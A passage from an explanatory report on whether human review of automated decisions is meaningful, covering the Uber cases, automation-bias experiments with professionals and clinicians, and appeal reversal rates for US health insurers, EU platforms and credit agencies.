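| Independence | Not mentioned | Some decisions made without the software | Separate reviewers for high-stakes decisions | Two people for remote biometric identification |
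| Recorded reasons | A record of the review | Reasons for accepting or rejecting | A log of overrides | Not mentioned |

The AI Act column is the thinnest because Article 14 is more about a system's design than any one person's case. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed the part of the Act that contains these duties. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) argues that both laws fall short on the quality of human oversight, and the table supports that view.

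The legal force of these standards is also limited or unclear. Under the ICO's draft, an organisation "must" provide a review that could change the decision, but the draft uses "should" for nearly everything else about the reviewer. The EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation and that its checklist is not a compliance test. Several organisations that answered the Dutch consultation asked the AP what legal status its guidance would have.

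None of the four sources explains how many criteria a review can fail before it stops being real. It seems sensible to treat some failures as disqualifying on their own. A reviewer who can't change the result, or who never sees the facts in dispute, hasn't reviewed the decision, however well she did everything else. A missing record is different because the review may still have been good, though the organisation will struggle to prove it.

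### What Uber couldn't show in court

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments in cases where drivers wanted information about the algorithms of Uber and a rival, Ola. The court largely granted their requests (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

One of the cases concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber messaged them that it had found fraud and that the decision was final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that nobody at Uber contacted the drivers personally or heard their side.

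In court, Uber described a much more careful process, in which its software only signalled possible fraud and one or more members of a Risk team in Kraków then investigated every case by hand. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which covers the earlier stage of the litigation, records that two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. The lower court accepted that humans had been meaningfully involved.

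The Court of Appeal held that Uber had in no way shown the Risk team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The judges had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber warned a driver, temporarily blocked the account, and had the team talk to the driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

Requiring two people to agree is a good safeguard in principle, but the drivers had no chance to give their evidence, and Uber had no record that would let a judge see what its staff had considered. The court found that Uber hadn't proved that the team in Kraków did anything meaningful, though it didn't find that the team never opened a file. Putting the burden of proof on Uber is reasonable, since only the company has the records.

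The finding about a symbolic review concerned Uber's team, not Ola. In Ola's case, a lower court had already decided in 2021 that software docked drivers' pay for invalid trips without human involvement.

Because the Uber deactivations counted as solely automated, the company had to tell the drivers which factors led to the decisions and how much weight each carried. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases and owed €584,000 in penalty payments, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

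### The fine of €824,990,000

The AP fined Uber for the automated suspensions and deactivations of 2018 to 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. This regulatory proceeding was separate from the litigation in which drivers sued for information. The French drivers' complaint reached France's data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020, and the AP took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

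The decision is dated 17 August 2026. The software flagged drivers for suspected fraud if, for instance, it classified them as having taken unnecessary detours or accepted trips they didn't mean to complete. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in the suspensions and permanent deactivations for low ratings.

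Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives Uber's defence. The company said that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a human always reviewed the case before Uber made a suspension permanent.

The two accounts of fraud cases are compatible. The AP objected to the temporary suspensions, while the Amsterdam court considered permanent deactivations, in which Uber claimed that humans were involved. A review before permanent deactivation comes too late for a driver who has already lost a week's income. The accounts of deactivations for low ratings conflict. The AP found that a computer sometimes deactivated drivers permanently, but Uber maintains that it never automated those decisions. The courts will have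 to settle the dispute from Uber's records.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and it excludes everyone the software suspended temporarily. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land calculates that the AP's fine was about 46 per cent of the maximum, based on Uber's turnover of roughly €44.5 billion in 2025.

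No court has made a final decision on Uber's appeal yet. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Uber may therefore pay much less, or nothing.

### Recruitment in 2027

European regulators will soon have to apply these standards to employers as part of the European Data Protection Board's 2027 action on automated decisions in recruitment. In such actions, each national authority that chooses to take part examines the subject in its own country, usually through questionnaires or formal investigations, and the Board combines the findings in a report.

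The ICO's talks with British employers suggest that most employers would say yes if a questionnaire asked whether a human reviews each rejection. The authorities would learn more by asking for a few actual cases in which someone at the company listened to the person affected and then decided, and for the number of times this happened. The Amsterdam judges never got this information from Uber.

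## How well human reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes

A reviewer can have all the authority, training, information and time that regulators ask for and still confirm a wrong refusal. Automation bias is the best-known reason, and it produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, as an underwriter would if she confirmed Nadia's refusal. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a strict way to measure errors of commission. Researchers ask people for their own judgement, then show them a wrong output from the AI and count how many drop a correct answer for the wrong one.

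Reviewers can also trust software too little. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even though it is usually right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. They may also follow the advice only when it fits their prejudices, which is called selective adherence. A reviewer who often disagrees with the software may therefore be correcting its mistakes or introducing new ones.

### Professionals in hiring and lending

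In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

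Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the AIs, and earned more if the chosen applicants had performed well. The researchers told those advised by the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they overrode it so often that they did no better than colleagues without an AI. The researchers concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

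The generic AI's discrimination still affected the professionals' choices. They somewhat favoured women without an AI, favoured neither sex with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. A weak influence can have this effect if it is always in the same direction. If an AI recommended the man in each of 1,000 evenly matched pairs and reviewers agreed 55 per cent of the time, they would choose 550 men and 450 women.

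The professionals' own preferences also affected their decisions, and the fair AI did not remove their nationality bias. In later interviews, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

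Reviewers in the experiment could disagree with the generic AI, but they had little chance of finding out that it was wrong. They had the same six facts about each applicant as the AI, and could not check receipts or phone anyone for more information.

### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which American participants followed biased advice much more closely. The 528 participants, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring, had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that their work histories were about equally good. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

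Without an AI, participants chose mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 75 per cent when a simulated AI favoured white candidates in about 74 per cent of its recommendations, and to 90 per cent when it recommended only white candidates. Participants chose mostly candidates from another group just as often when the AI recommended only that group. Even participants who called the recommendations poor changed their choices.

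These participants may have deferred more than the JRC's professionals because they had less at stake and less information. The candidates were equally good, so an AI recommendation was a convenient way to break the tie. The mistake lay in the pattern of choices rather than in any one choice, and each participant saw only two sets of biased recommendations. A manager who reviews one rejection at a time has the same problem, so an employer can't rely on case reviewers to find discrimination and needs someone to compare the results for whole groups.

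### Radiologists and language models

People disagree about what makes a hiring decision right, so it is hard to say how often reviewers in hiring are right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that this disagreement also makes it hard to prove that software has unduly influenced reviewers. Doctors are easier to study because researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked alone, while the other radiologists saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats.

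| Advice | How often the AI was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

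As the last column shows, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step reasoning as without it, which doesn't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that such reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors. The AI was also right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. That alone could add up to 5 points to a radiologist's score, which is most of the format's 7.2-point lead over a bare diagnosis. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for the AI's correctness, but the researchers found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all were wrong.

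Doctors use ranked lists of diagnoses to keep an open mind, but when the AI supplied the list, they followed its wrong first choice at least twice as often as they followed a wrong single diagnosis. A bank that gave its underwriter five ranked reasons for refusing Nadia might see a similar result, because a longer answer can look more thorough than it is.

Experience offers only some protection against an algorithm's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,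 the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

### Officials and stereotypes

The findings on public officials are less simple. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023 on whether people follow a prediction about a teacher's performance when other evidence contradicts it. In the first, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this but also found "selective adherence", meaning that people followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

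The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. The result also shows that selective adherence isn't inevitable, though officials may be more careful when they know researchers are studying them than in their usual work.

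### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

Child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were accidentally tested on how well they catch an algorithm's mistakes in their everyday work. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

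For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the tool, so staff sometimes saw an incorrect score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool was introduced.

The workers did use the tool. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45 per cent of cases, but shifted towards those with high scores. They also did not follow many of the wrong scores. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range, so the workers' suspicions were often right.

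They were less good at spotting families whom the tool had overrated. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases in which the screen showed that they needed approval not to investigate, and a modestly lower share, 57 per cent, of those in which it showed this by mistake. For most other scores, the researchers saw no such clear difference between overrated families and correctly rated ones. This matters for people like Nadia, whose score was also too high. The researchers counted a score as a mistake if it differed from the one the model was meant to give, which could itself be wrong about a family.

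Unlike most participants in experiments, the child-welfare workers could listen to the caller and open the original records, which still contained the correct information. They also had time to look and permission to disagree with the tool. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a file without a score. De-Arteaga and her colleagues don't know whether staff hired later would do as well. An employer that replaces experienced recruiters with people who have only used the dashboard may lose this skill without noticing.

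The hotline workers were also doing their own job, with real children at risk. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 experiments, of which nine found automation bias. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks like their usual ones. But the mammogram experiment shows that expertise and a familiar task aren't enough to prevent automation bias. Those radiologists had only the image to check the suggestion against, while the hotline workers had the caller's account and the records.

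### Judges who override a forecast

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. They estimated how accurate the overrides were by comparing judges who handled similar cases. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking details.

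The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The hotline staff had scores calculated from wrong inputs, and they could see the right ones. The judges were mostly second-guessing a forecast of someone's future behavior, which people are bad at. A reviewer is therefore likely to be more useful to Nadia, who has a false debt on her file, than to an applicant whose file is correct but who believes she is a better risk than the model predicts. The second applicant may be right, but her reviewer needs new information about her rather than just a different hunch.

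### Explanations

Lawmakers' most common remedy is to have the output explained to the reviewer. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A reviewer can easily check "unpaid phone debt of £180" against a receipt, but a chart of the weights of 200 factors is hard to check, and an underwriter who can't check it may simply be impressed by it.

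Several results suggest that explanations are often unhelpful. The JRC's interface showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but the discrimination still got through. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation is therefore likely to raise agreement with the software, and to improve error detection only if the reviewer can compare it with something else.

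### Warnings on selected cases

Warnings are more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained serious, deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice, based on the average of ratings from three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

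The score covered all six cases, so it can't be used to work out how many more errors the doctors caught. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. A light like this would not have helped Nadia, because three more models using the same credit file would all have counted the phone debt as real.

A warning can instead come from the model's own uncertainty. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine this idea for loans and criminal justice. They measure uncertainty as entropy. If p is the predicted probability that a borrower will default, then

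H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50 per cent. Nadia's 14 per cent gives an H of 0.58. If her bank flagged every case with an H above 0.8, it would warn its underwriter about applicants with a default risk between about 24 and 76 per cent, all far above its limit of 10 per cent, but not about those close to the limit. Flagging scores near the limit would work better, though it would still miss an error like Nadia's.

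Some designers prefer to hide uncertain predictions, so that the reviewer has to decide alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding them from clinicians reduced the harm from bad advice but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is there. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Sargeant and colleagues think that warnings are safer than hiding predictions under British equality law, partly because models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so hiding predictions would make members of those groups wait more often for a slower and less consistent decision. They leave open whether warnings lead to better decisions.

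### Deciding before seeing the output

The EDPS's idea of having reviewers record their own view first has some experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* counts it among the methods that reduce over-reliance. In the best-known test, a 2021 online experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 199 people judged how to replace ingredients in meals with healthier ones. They followed wrong AI advice less often when the design made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, than when it gave them ordinary explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses review software by staff preference may end up with a less effective version.

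The kind of view reviewers commit to also matters. The professionals in the JRC's study stated their preferences about gender, nationality and other traits before they saw any applicants, and the researchers showed those preferences back to them. This gave them a general opinion to defend, whereas an underwriter who first writes down whether Nadia can afford the loan has a view of her particular case.

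This method takes time, since the reviewer has to read the whole file even when the software is right. An agency could save it for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. The agency could also use it on a random sample of cases to see how often its staff change their minds once they see the score.

### Training, and the effort of disagreeing

Training alone looks like a weak safeguard against an algorithm's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors who were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 points lower, after adjustment, than those given error-free ones.

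That gap overstates how badly the errors misled the doctors, because the comparison group had correct recommendations to rely on. A doctor who ignored every wrong recommendation could still have scored lower than that group. A group working without AI would have separated the harm of wrong recommendations from the benefit of correct ones. The study also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the trained doctors were clearly still misled.

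Wilson and colleagues tried a different kind of training, in which some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they read the résumés. These participants seemed about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the result is not yet strong enough for employers to rely on.

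Reviewers may catch more of an algorithm's mistakes if disagreeing with it is easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. The Home Office's immigration tool made disagreeing harder than agreeing, because only officials who disagreed with it had to write an explanation.

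### Green's argument against relying on oversight

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human input be meaningful. All of them rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green thinks the evidence is against this.

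He also argues that if reviewers can't catch an algorithm's mistakes, a promise of human oversight gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies adopt algorithms they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can blame the official who clicked "approve". The British benefits department pointed to human oversight when it defended its fraud model despite the disparities it had found.

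Green would shift the burden to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their planned form of oversight works before using it. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Commenting on the AI Act in a policy brief, ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly argues that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

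Imperfect review still catches some mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude this from the hotline, where full automation would have acted on every wrong score. Review also makes a particular person answerable for the decision and gives the individual affected someone to talk to. Both matter even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software.

Imperfect review reduces the number of mistakes only if reviewers correct more than they add. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and reviewers correct 30 per cent of the wrong ones, or 150. If they also wrongly change 2 per cent of the 9,500 good decisions, they add 190 mistakes and the total rises. If they wrongly change only 1 per cent, they add 95 and the total falls. The bail judges show that reviewers can add more mistakes than they correct, though the two kinds of mistake may not do equal harm.

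The reply is a good reason to keep reviewers, but it doesn't answer Green's complaint about using them as an excuse. An agency can have people check its decisions and still have to prove that the algorithm is fit for use without them. His demand for evidence is also reasonable, since the experiments above mostly needed fewer than 1,500 people and a few hours of their time. But reviewers may do better in a test than at work, because they know they are being tested and don't have 200 more cases waiting. An agency would need to repeat the test under normal working conditions, for example by slipping known errors into the reviewers' queue.

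### Review after a complaint

All of these studies examine people who review an output before it takes effect. Gaudeul and colleagues distinguish this from the review of a decision that someone has appealed, which their experiment does not cover. Nadia can request the second kind of human review, so the evidence only partly applies to her.

A reviewer who handles a complaint has some advantages. She knows that someone disputes the result, and often why. She may have a receipt that the software didn't have, which makes her situation more like that of the hotline staff than that of the JRC's professionals. Mistakes should also be more common among the cases she reviews. In the earlier example of the phone operator's usable notice, 5 per cent of all refusals were wrong, compared with 12 per cent of those that reached a reviewer. And because people rarely complain about being approved, she rarely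 has the chance to turn a correct approval into a wrongful refusal, although she can still lend to someone who won't repay.

The reviewer also has disadvantages that the experiments don't measure. Her employer has already acted on the decision, and changing it may mean admitting a mistake, finding the money or upsetting a colleague. If disagreeing with a suggested label takes too much effort for many people, reopening a closed file probably does too. She can't easily form a view before learning the outcome, because she knows from the complaint that the bank refused. Her employer could at least hide the score until she has read the evidence.

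Reviewers do best when they can compare the output with independent facts, and this seems the safest finding to apply to complaints teams. The 55 per cent in the JRC's experiment and the radiologists' 30 per cent are not estimates of how often a complaints team will side with the software. Researchers could measure that by giving two groups of underwriters the same wrong refusals and the same documents. They would tell one group that the refusals were drafts, and the other that the bank had already sent them and the customers had complained.

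## What happens when people contest a decision

An organisation's reversal rate is the share of contested decisions that it changes in the person's favour. American health insurers, online platforms in Europe and American credit agencies handle very large numbers of challenges, and regulators have studied at least some of the results. In one American health programme, the rate was 3 per cent at one stage of appeal and 99.7 per cent for one insurer's refusals of nursing care. Neither figure alone is enough to judge how good the reviewers are.

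### Appealing to a Medicare Advantage insurer

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members get it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member. The insurer keeps more of that money if it pays for less care. The insurer usually requires prior authorisation for expensive treatments, meaning the doctor must get its approval first.

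The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explains the first appeal in *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan* and the second in *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. A case goes through these steps:

1. The doctor asks the insurer to approve the treatment. Since the start of 2026, the insurer has had seven days to answer, or 72 hours if the request is urgent.
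2. If the insurer refuses, the patient, a representative or the doctor has 65 days from the date of the notice to appeal to the insurer.
3. The insurer reconsiders within 30 days, or 72 hours if the case is urgent.
4. If it still refuses any part of the request, it must send the file to an independent reviewer, who has the same time limits. The patient doesn't have to ask.
5. A patient who loses again can go to an administrative law judge, and eventually to a federal court.

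Most cases stop after the refusal. The health research organisation KFF counted 52.8 million requests in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of those at least partly:

4.1 million × 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 380,000

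Appeals therefore changed about 9 per cent of all refusals, while some 3.6 million refusals never reached an appeal.

Insurers must now publish their own refusal and reversal rates. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people contested. These figures don't show that insurers became stricter because, unlike the earlier ones, they leave out smaller insurers and treat urgent requests separately. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so a reversal rate of zero may mean that an insurer rejected every appeal or received none.

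The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has looked more closely at skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that the 19 insurers it covered refused 12 per cent of requests for admission in June 2024. Patients and doctors appealed against 18 per cent of the refusals and won 95 per cent of the time. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its contested refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Successful appeals took about six days on average, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, and patients often spent that time in hospital.

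An insurer that reverses its denials for almost everyone who appeals either makes poor first decisions or doesn't want to defend them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers avoid defending denials because their public star ratings suffer if the independent reviewer disagrees with them. An insurer that expects few appeals can therefore refuse at first and pay only for the people who object. The inspector general has suggested, more charitably, that the prospect of outside review makes insurers take the first appeal seriously.

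Outside review can't be the whole explanation, though. The same insurers reversed only 43 per cent of contested refusals for rehabilitation hospitals and 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals, even though those cases go to the same independent reviewer. Such stays cost more, so insurers may have had more reason to defend those refusals.

### How many refusals involved an algorithm?

Nobody publishes that number. The state regulators' association surveyed 93 insurers and found that 84 per cent used AI, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Among those selling individual health insurance, 68 per cent were using it for prior authorisation or exploring the idea. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* reports that many insurers don't document the accuracy of their models, so they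 may not know how well the models work.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests that the inspector general studied. It refused 14 per cent, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals on appeal. Families of two members who died are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that a naviHealth tool called nH Predict overrode doctors' judgement. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). A spokesperson has said that the company doesn't use the tool to decide on coverage (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The high reversal rate suggests that something was wrong with naviHealth's first decisions, but it doesn't show whether software or staff were to blame. A bill before Congress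 would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they refused with the help of such technology.

### Unpaid claims in marketplace plans

Americans who don't get insurance from an employer or the government can buy it on a marketplace such as HealthCare.gov. If the insurer refuses to pay for treatment they have already had, they generally have 180 days to appeal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds the refusal, they can take some kinds of dispute to an independent reviewer, but they have to request that review themselves.

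In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov refused 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, about 19 per cent of the total. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports at least 262,982 appeals, or 0.3 per cent of the refusals. Insurers reversed 34 per cent of the contested refusals according to KFF's stated rate, or 37 per cent according to its counts. Only 5,881 appeals are known to have gone on to an independent reviewer, roughly one for every 14,500 refusals. In a 2023 survey, 34 per cent of marketplace members knew they could appeal to an independent reviewer.

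The appeal rate isn't quite as bad as it looks, because some refusals leave patients with nothing to appeal. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as duplicate claims and missing information, for a quarter of refusals, and cited a lack of medical need for only 5 per cent. But they listed another 36 per cent of the reasons as "other", so nobody outside the companies can tell how many refusals deserved a challenge.

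### Complaints about online platforms

Suppose a video platform's software mistakes a baker's bread knife for a weapon and removes her video. The platform must send her the statement of reasons that the Digital Services Act requires and file a copy, without her personal data, in the European Commission's public database. She can complain to the platform and can also take the dispute to a private body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. It charges her little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if she wins. The platform doesn't have to follow the decision, but she can still go to court.

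Platforms have filed billions of statements since the database opened in September 2023, many of them about product listings on shopping sites. The Commission reported in early 2026 that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed almost 50 million, or 30 per cent. Even if platforms had issued only 5 billion statements in that time, users would have contested about 3 per cent of them. Complaining often takes only a few taps, so effort can't explain most of the uncontested decisions. Many of the restrictions probably don't matter enough to anyone to prompt a complaint.

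Very few users go further. According to the Commission, the out-of-court bodies handled just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They found against the platform in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

A finding against a platform doesn't always mean that someone examined the content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, decides for the user by default if the platform fails to hand over the post in question. In its first transparency report, published in 2025, it reported overturning more than three-quarters of some 1,500 decisions, but many of these reversals were defaults. If the baker won by default, the result wouldn't show whether the platform's software can recognise a bread knife.

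In these statements, platforms disclose more about their use of software than American insurers do, but they fill in the forms themselves. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million statements that eight large social media services filed in the database's first 100 days. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent and that X's data had the most problems. The database also doesn't record what happened after a complaint, so researchers can't use it to compare how often automated and human decisions are reversed.

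### A credit dispute in two codes

If Nadia lived in Ohio, she could dispute the false phone debt under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Say she writes the credit agency a page explaining that the phone company, Larkfield Mobile, sent the bill to her old address and that she paid it two years ago. She encloses the receipt. The agency has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more information during those 30 days. It must notify Larkfield and pass on all the relevant information within five business days.

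The agency does this through e-OSCAR, a computer network set up by the big credit agencies. A clerk or a program reduces Nadia's letter to one or two codes from a standard list, perhaps the one for a debt the consumer says she has paid, and may add a short comment. Until 2013 the network couldn't carry documents, so her receipt would have stayed at the agency. It can now carry scans, but someone has to attach them.

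Larkfield then checks the form against its own records. If an employee only compares the debt on the form with the one on Larkfield's computer, the two will match, because the agency got its entry from that computer. Larkfield then replies that it has verified the debt, and the agency keeps it on file. If Larkfield can't verify the debt or doesn't reply in time, the agency must delete it. The agency must tell Nadia the result within five business days of finishing the investigation. If she loses, she can add a short statement to her file or sue.

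Software matches incoming records to people's files, transmits the disputes, and can compare the codes with a lender's data. Lenders' scoring models then use whatever remains on the file.

### What regulators and courts made of the investigations

No one regularly publishes a count of how many credit disputes succeed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said Equifax alone handled about 765,000 disputes a month when it announced a $15 million penalty against the company in January 2025. It found that Equifax had ignored documents that consumers sent and had let deleted errors reappear. The same month, the CFPB sued Experian, alleging that it conducted sham investigations and accepted lenders' answers uncritically. Experian denied wrongdoing.

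The best figures on outcomes are old and come from two Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studies of credit reports. In the first, published in 2012, researchers helped 1,001 people go through their reports. About a quarter found an error that might matter and disputed it, and roughly four in five of those got some change to a report. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC went back to 121 people with unresolved disputes. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed entry was right, while 84 still thought at least part of it was wrong. Of those 84, 38 planned to continue their dispute and 46 planned to give up.

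American courts have required more than a comparison of two computer records, at least in principle. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a reasonable investigation by an agency may have to go beyond repeating what the lender reported. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), another appeals court applied similar reasoning to lenders. The bank had insisted that Linda Johnson was jointly responsible for her former husband's credit card account. Its staff confirmed this from a computer summary without looking for the original application. The court upheld a jury's verdict that this wasn't a reasonable investigation.

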